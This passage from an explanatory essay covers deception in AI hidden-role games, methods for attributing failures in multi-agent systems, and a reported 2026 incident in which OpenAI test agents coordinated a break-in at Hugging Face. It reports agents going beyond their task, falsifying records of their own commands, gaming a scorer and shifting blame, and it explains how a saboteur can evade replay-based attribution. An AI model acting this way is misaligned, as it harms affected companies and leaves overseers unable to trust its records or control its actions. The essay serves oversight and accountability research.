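| Quan and colleagues | Vote out the spy | 67% | 83–90% |
| Saad and colleagues, 2026 frontier models | Name both saboteurs | 17% | 48–72% |
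| Kao and colleagues, GPT-4o games | Name at least one mafia member | 38% | 52% |

The random figures for the two Werewolf studies leave out special roles that help the honest side, such as the seer, so these roles may account for some of the margin in Gao and colleagues' games. *WOLF* also requires a majority to vote somebody out, so its villagers may have lost partly because they couldn't agree.

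Models detect culprits better than chance in four of the five studies, but far from reliably. *WOLF* supports the claim that they are weak detectors. The claim that they hide better than they detect fails in Quan and colleagues' game, where they can't lie.

A fairer test would have each model play both roles against the same opponents, as Ahn and colleagues did. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 12 models, so skill at deception doesn't seem to be outpacing other skills. But a model that wins often as a crewmate may still be poor at identifying impostors, because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks. Crewmates won 105 of the first 192 matches, and only 7 of those wins came from voting out the impostors.

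The comparison with people is also incomplete. Kao and colleagues compare models with humans only at hiding their role. Saad and colleagues tested their trained detectors on 20 Avalon games played by people. The detectors identified both evil players in 20 to 47 per cent of games, depending on the training method, while random guessing would be right in 10 per cent. Saad and colleagues don't report how well human players would have done from the same position.

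The evidence on the newest models covers only detection. Saad and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol detect saboteurs in written games, but not how well either model hides as a saboteur. The claim that models deceive better than they detect deception therefore rests mostly on older models, and on games whose rules often favour the deceivers.

### Theory of mind or learned patterns of talk

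A player can catch a saboteur by working out what each person knew and wanted, or by recognising how saboteurs usually talk. Both methods can win games, but only the first is likely to work against a saboteur who talks in an unfamiliar way.

Some results suggest that modelling other players helps. The spies in Quan and colleagues' games won more often when they first inferred everyone's role. In Saad and colleagues' games, mission results alone were enough to identify the saboteurs in only 12 of 250 cases, so the detectors had to get most of their evidence from the discussion.

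However, that discussion may contain easier clues. The models that wrote it were given each speaker's role and a tactic to follow, such as sharing evidence or inventing an accusation. The tactics for the most skilled honest players and the most skilled saboteurs came from separate lists, so a detector could learn to recognise the tactics without tracking what anyone believed.

The effects of training fit this suspicion. After training on 225 of these games, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 18 games, up from 12 and equal to Claude Opus 5.5. On the human games, the trained model named both evil players 35 per cent of the time. The untrained model did so 20 per cent of the time with the same prompt, but 40 per cent with a different one. Training did improve the detectors' round-by-round judgements of human players, so some of what they learned carried over. But much of the gain seems specific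 to the artificial dialogue.

Win rates can also change for reasons unrelated to understanding other players. In Ahn and colleagues' matches with GPT-4.1-mini, changing only how the crewmates' software handled memory and planning lowered the impostors' win rate from 60 to 25 per cent. None of the crewmates' wins in either condition came from a vote.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping a player's words the same and changing what that player could have seen. Suppose a crewmate says "I saw Red in Storage" in two versions of a game. In one version she was in Storage at the time, and in the other she was across the map. A detector that tracks what players know should rate her as trustworthy in the first version and suspicious in the second, while one that relies on wording would rate her the same in both.

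## Finding which AI agent caused a failure

Failure attribution means working out which member of a team of AI agents was responsible for a failure, and at which step. Each agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, and the agents pass work to one another. When their final answer is wrong, usually none of them intended it. Developers often know less about what went wrong than players in a hidden-role game, who know that somebody sabotaged the mission.

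### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed this as a research problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built a test set for it, Who&When. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed. Suppose a planner, a searcher and a calculator have to work out what a museum visit will cost a family. At step 4 the searcher copies last year's ticket price, and at step 9 the calculator uses it. If the right price at step 4 would have led to the right total, step 4 is a decisive error and the searcher is responsible. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. If a checking agent let the old price through at step 6, the benchmark would still name the searcher, although the checking agent could also have saved the task.

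This is the but-for test applied to single steps, and it has the same weakness. If the calculator also forgot one of the children, correcting either mistake alone would still leave the total wrong, so neither would be decisive. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids this by assuming that the agents act correctly after the corrected step. But taken literally, that assumption makes the first mistake in every run decisive, even if it was harmless. The people who labelled the data instead used their judgement to look for the most serious mistakes.

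The test set contains 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are therefore also attributions, based on what the experts thought would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

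Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model find the error. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. On the hand-built system, no method found the right step more than 8.77 per cent of the time.

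Small errors of judgement add up in a long log. If a model reads step by step and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct steps, it has a 21 per cent chance of getting through 30 correct steps to reach the real mistake. Repeatedly halving a log of 64 steps to find the mistake takes six choices, and a model that makes each one correctly 80 per cent of the time gets all six right 26 per cent of the time.

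The models in these tests are several generations old, so current models may score higher. But *ReplayRCA* (2026), a later benchmark, still describes the reported step accuracies on Who&When as low.

### Replaying a run with one action changed

A developer can often repeat a run of software agents, whereas Cara can't repeat the evening with Ana kept in her room. The developer restores the run to the moment before a suspect step, substitutes a better action, and lets the agents continue. *ReCast* (2026) uses this procedure to define a decisive error. Its definition allows the agents to make new mistakes after the correction, while Zhang and colleagues' definition does not.

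One replay isn't enough, because there is usually some randomness in a language model's output. Suppose the museum team sometimes notices the old price by itself, and gets the right total in 8 of 20 replays that keep the searcher's mistake. A single success after correcting the mistake would then prove little. If the team succeeds in 16 of 20 replays with the right price, the correction has raised the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent.

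*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures this kind of shift. It treats the run as a structural causal model, has the agent choose again at one step, and compares the resulting outcomes. It also uses the Shapley value to handle steps whose effects depend on each other. The paper validates the method on artificial cases with a known cause, so its accuracy on real failures is less certain.

Other methods use replay for different purposes. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, which keeps the conversation fixed up to one agent's message and tries alternatives to that message. CausalFlow looks for a replacement step that turns a failure into a success. AgenTracer uses replays and deliberately planted faults to produce training examples for a model that traces errors.

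*ReplayRCA* uses replay to score other systems' diagnoses. A diagnosis scores well if changing the action it picks improves the outcome, even if the experts would have picked a different one. In the museum example, picking the checker's action at step 6 could score as well as picking the searcher's at step 4. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges that an effective intervention need not be the earliest cause. Such a diagnosis is enough for repairing the team, but assigning blame requires knowing which agent introduced the mistake.

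Replay may also be impossible, for example when the agents sent emails to real people. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict whether a small repair would have prevented the failure. It then applies rules to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on. This avoids re-running anything, but the result depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

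### Agents with something to hide

Most of these methods treat the agent that caused the failure as faulty rather than strategic, so a method that works well on accidents can fail on sabotage. *ReplayRCA*, for example, states that the agent in its supervision test is not adversarial.

Suppose a team succeeds 80 per cent of the time if one agent does its step properly, and never if it doesn't. An honest agent gets the step wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails because of such a mistake, letting the agent choose again gives it a 90 per cent chance of getting the step right, which raises the team's success rate from 0 to 72 per cent. A saboteur gets the step wrong on purpose 90 per cent of the time, so letting it choose again raises the rate to only 8 per cent. The saboteur's step looks less important because it would nearly always get the step wrong again.

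Substituting a correct action solves this problem unless the saboteur would then spoil a later step, in which case the task still fails. A developer who suspects sabotage should therefore replay the run with all of the suspected agent's later actions replaced too.

The rules for assigning blame can also help a guilty agent avoid it. *VerifyMAS* (2026) allows several agents to be responsible, but tells its model to leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions contributed to the failure. This protects an agent that followed bad instructions in good faith, but it also gives a guilty agent a reason to claim that it was only following instructions.

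There are already signs that some agents mislead rather than just make mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or overreached to complete the task, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR (2026) knows of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. But an agent that tries to look successful has an incentive to misreport its work, even if it isn't trying to harm the team.

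Few studies examine whether agents shift blame for a shared failure, and apparent blame-shifting can have an innocent explanation. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether agents are worse at tracing a defect to their own company than to another. In three-company chains, GPT agents were right 13.4 per cent of the time when the defect began in their own company and 44.3 per cent when it began elsewhere. For Claude agents, the figures were 42.5 and 59.6 per cent.

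The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for each agent's distance from the defect. An agent at the point where the defect enters sees the defect in the material it receives, so it blames whoever came before. Even with only one company in the chain, accuracy one link from the defect ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 per cent, depending on where the defect entered.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tests for self-serving judgement more directly. Two partners made risky decisions together, and each estimated its own share of the outcome. In one comparison, the partner in the safer position claimed 43.4 per cent of the credit for good outcomes and 43.0 per cent of the blame for bad ones. The partner in the riskier position accepted somewhat less blame than it claimed credit. This bias in judgement doesn't show that an agent would knowingly accuse another.

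In *POIROT* (2026), each agent assesses its own work, reads the other agents' assessments, and votes on which agent was at fault. The researchers plant the faults, so they know the right answer. In one scenario, a doctor agent in a rehabilitation team misreports how much pain a patient is in. This doesn't test what happens when an agent plans to escape blame. A harder test would reward the doctor agent for not being voted at fault and check whether its self-assessment remained honest. Most of the evidence so far on agents that conceal deliberate sabotage comes from hidden-role games.

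### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them organised the break-in on an improvised message board.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but it didn't yet know which model was behind them.

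Three clues connected the intrusion to OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI says its staff were investigating a separate alert when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Stolen credentials can be passed between many people, so the matching credentials alone showed only that the two companies might be looking at the same incident. All three matches together would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

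The next task was to find the individual agents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

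At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the author of only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI then provided the transcripts of every agent it could find that had used the board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to a specific action and another 6 to a likely author. Because they couldn't trace one message, the true share written by known agents could be anywhere from about 95 to almost 100 per cent.

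Cara forgot about Ben's friend at the window. An investigator can check for this kind of omission by picking traces at random and seeing whether anyone on the list of suspects could have left each one.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The second figure depends more on what counts as taking part, because it includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as looking for credentials. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the agents because the transcripts were too long for three people to read.

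GPT-5.6 Sol also powered roughly 5 per cent of the suspect agents, and an unreleased research model powered the rest. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading account.

Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and in about 7 per cent the agents had falsified some records of their own commands. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

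### What the agents knew

In the transcripts, METR found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was part of the task. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. These findings suggest that the agents understood more than early outside accounts had supposed, such as a late July article in Fortune (2026) which said they may not have considered their work cheating.

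An agent can know that an act is forbidden without wanting to cause harm. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the classifier labeled 97 as hoping to learn how ExploitGym scored them and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR had no time to check these labels carefully.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. This explains much of their behaviour. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents had worked out answers that would have passed the test. An investigator who assumed the agents knew there was no such check could not explain why they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer.

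### Whose act made the difference

It is much harder to say which agents made the difference. One agent started the main message board without knowing that others had started a different board about five hours earlier. Without that agent, the others might well have found each other anyway. With some 700 participants, removing one would often have changed little.

Replaying the incident with one agent removed might help, but the investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR says that investigators in cases like this need to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. Even then, a replay would have to recreate the timing of messages among hundreds of agents.

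The tasks, the training and staff decisions are possible causes too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and OpenAI suspects that some are impossible. The 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar misbehaviour. In late June, staff had traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. A method such as *ReCast*, which considers only the models' actions, would miss all of these causes.

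### What identifiers and action records can establish

An agent identifier is a label that links an action to a particular agent, and an action record lists what that agent did. Until early July 2026, OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service, so no one could tell from the credentials alone which agent had used it. OpenAI removed these credentials from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, just before it restarted the tests that led to the break-in.

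During the break-in, the agents had trouble telling one another apart. They chose their own names on the board, and on 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name. Some then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents had published keys by the end of that day, and METR counted 429 signed messages. A valid signature shows that the key's holder wrote the message, but not who the holder is, because any agent could publish a key under any name. An identifier that an outside party issues and checks would be stronger, though someone could still steal and use it.

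Even perfect identifiers would answer only some of Cara's four questions:

| Question | What identifiers and records can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which act took place? | The recorded actions and their order | Missing or falsified actions |
| Who performed it? | Which agent's identifier was in use | Whether someone else was using it, and who gave the agent its instructions |
| Did it make the difference? | What happened afterwards | What would have happened otherwise |
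| What did the agent know? | What information reached it | Whether it understood and believed that information |

Records of an agent's reasoning can help with the last question. In July, the agents tampered with the records of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't look at it. This made the reasoning records especially useful. If later agents learn that investigators rely on these records, they may reason less candidly, just as Ben's crumbs became less informative once he knew that Cara was looking for them.

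Detailed records also reduce privacy. If Ana has an agent that buys her groceries, books her doctor's appointments and answers her email, a complete record of its actions would reveal much about her life. A permanent identifier would let anyone who sees it in several places connect those activities. Companies have secrets to protect too. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures, although METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was left out.

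One compromise is to give the agent a different identifier for each service and have a trusted party keep the list that connects them to Ana. An investigator would need a good reason to see the list. But whoever keeps it becomes a target for thieves and has to decide which reasons are good enough. Someone who wants to use an agent for harm can also run one without an identifier, unless the services it needs refuse unidentified agents. Refusing them would shut out people with legitimate reasons for anonymity, such as a whistleblower whose agent sends documents to a journalist.
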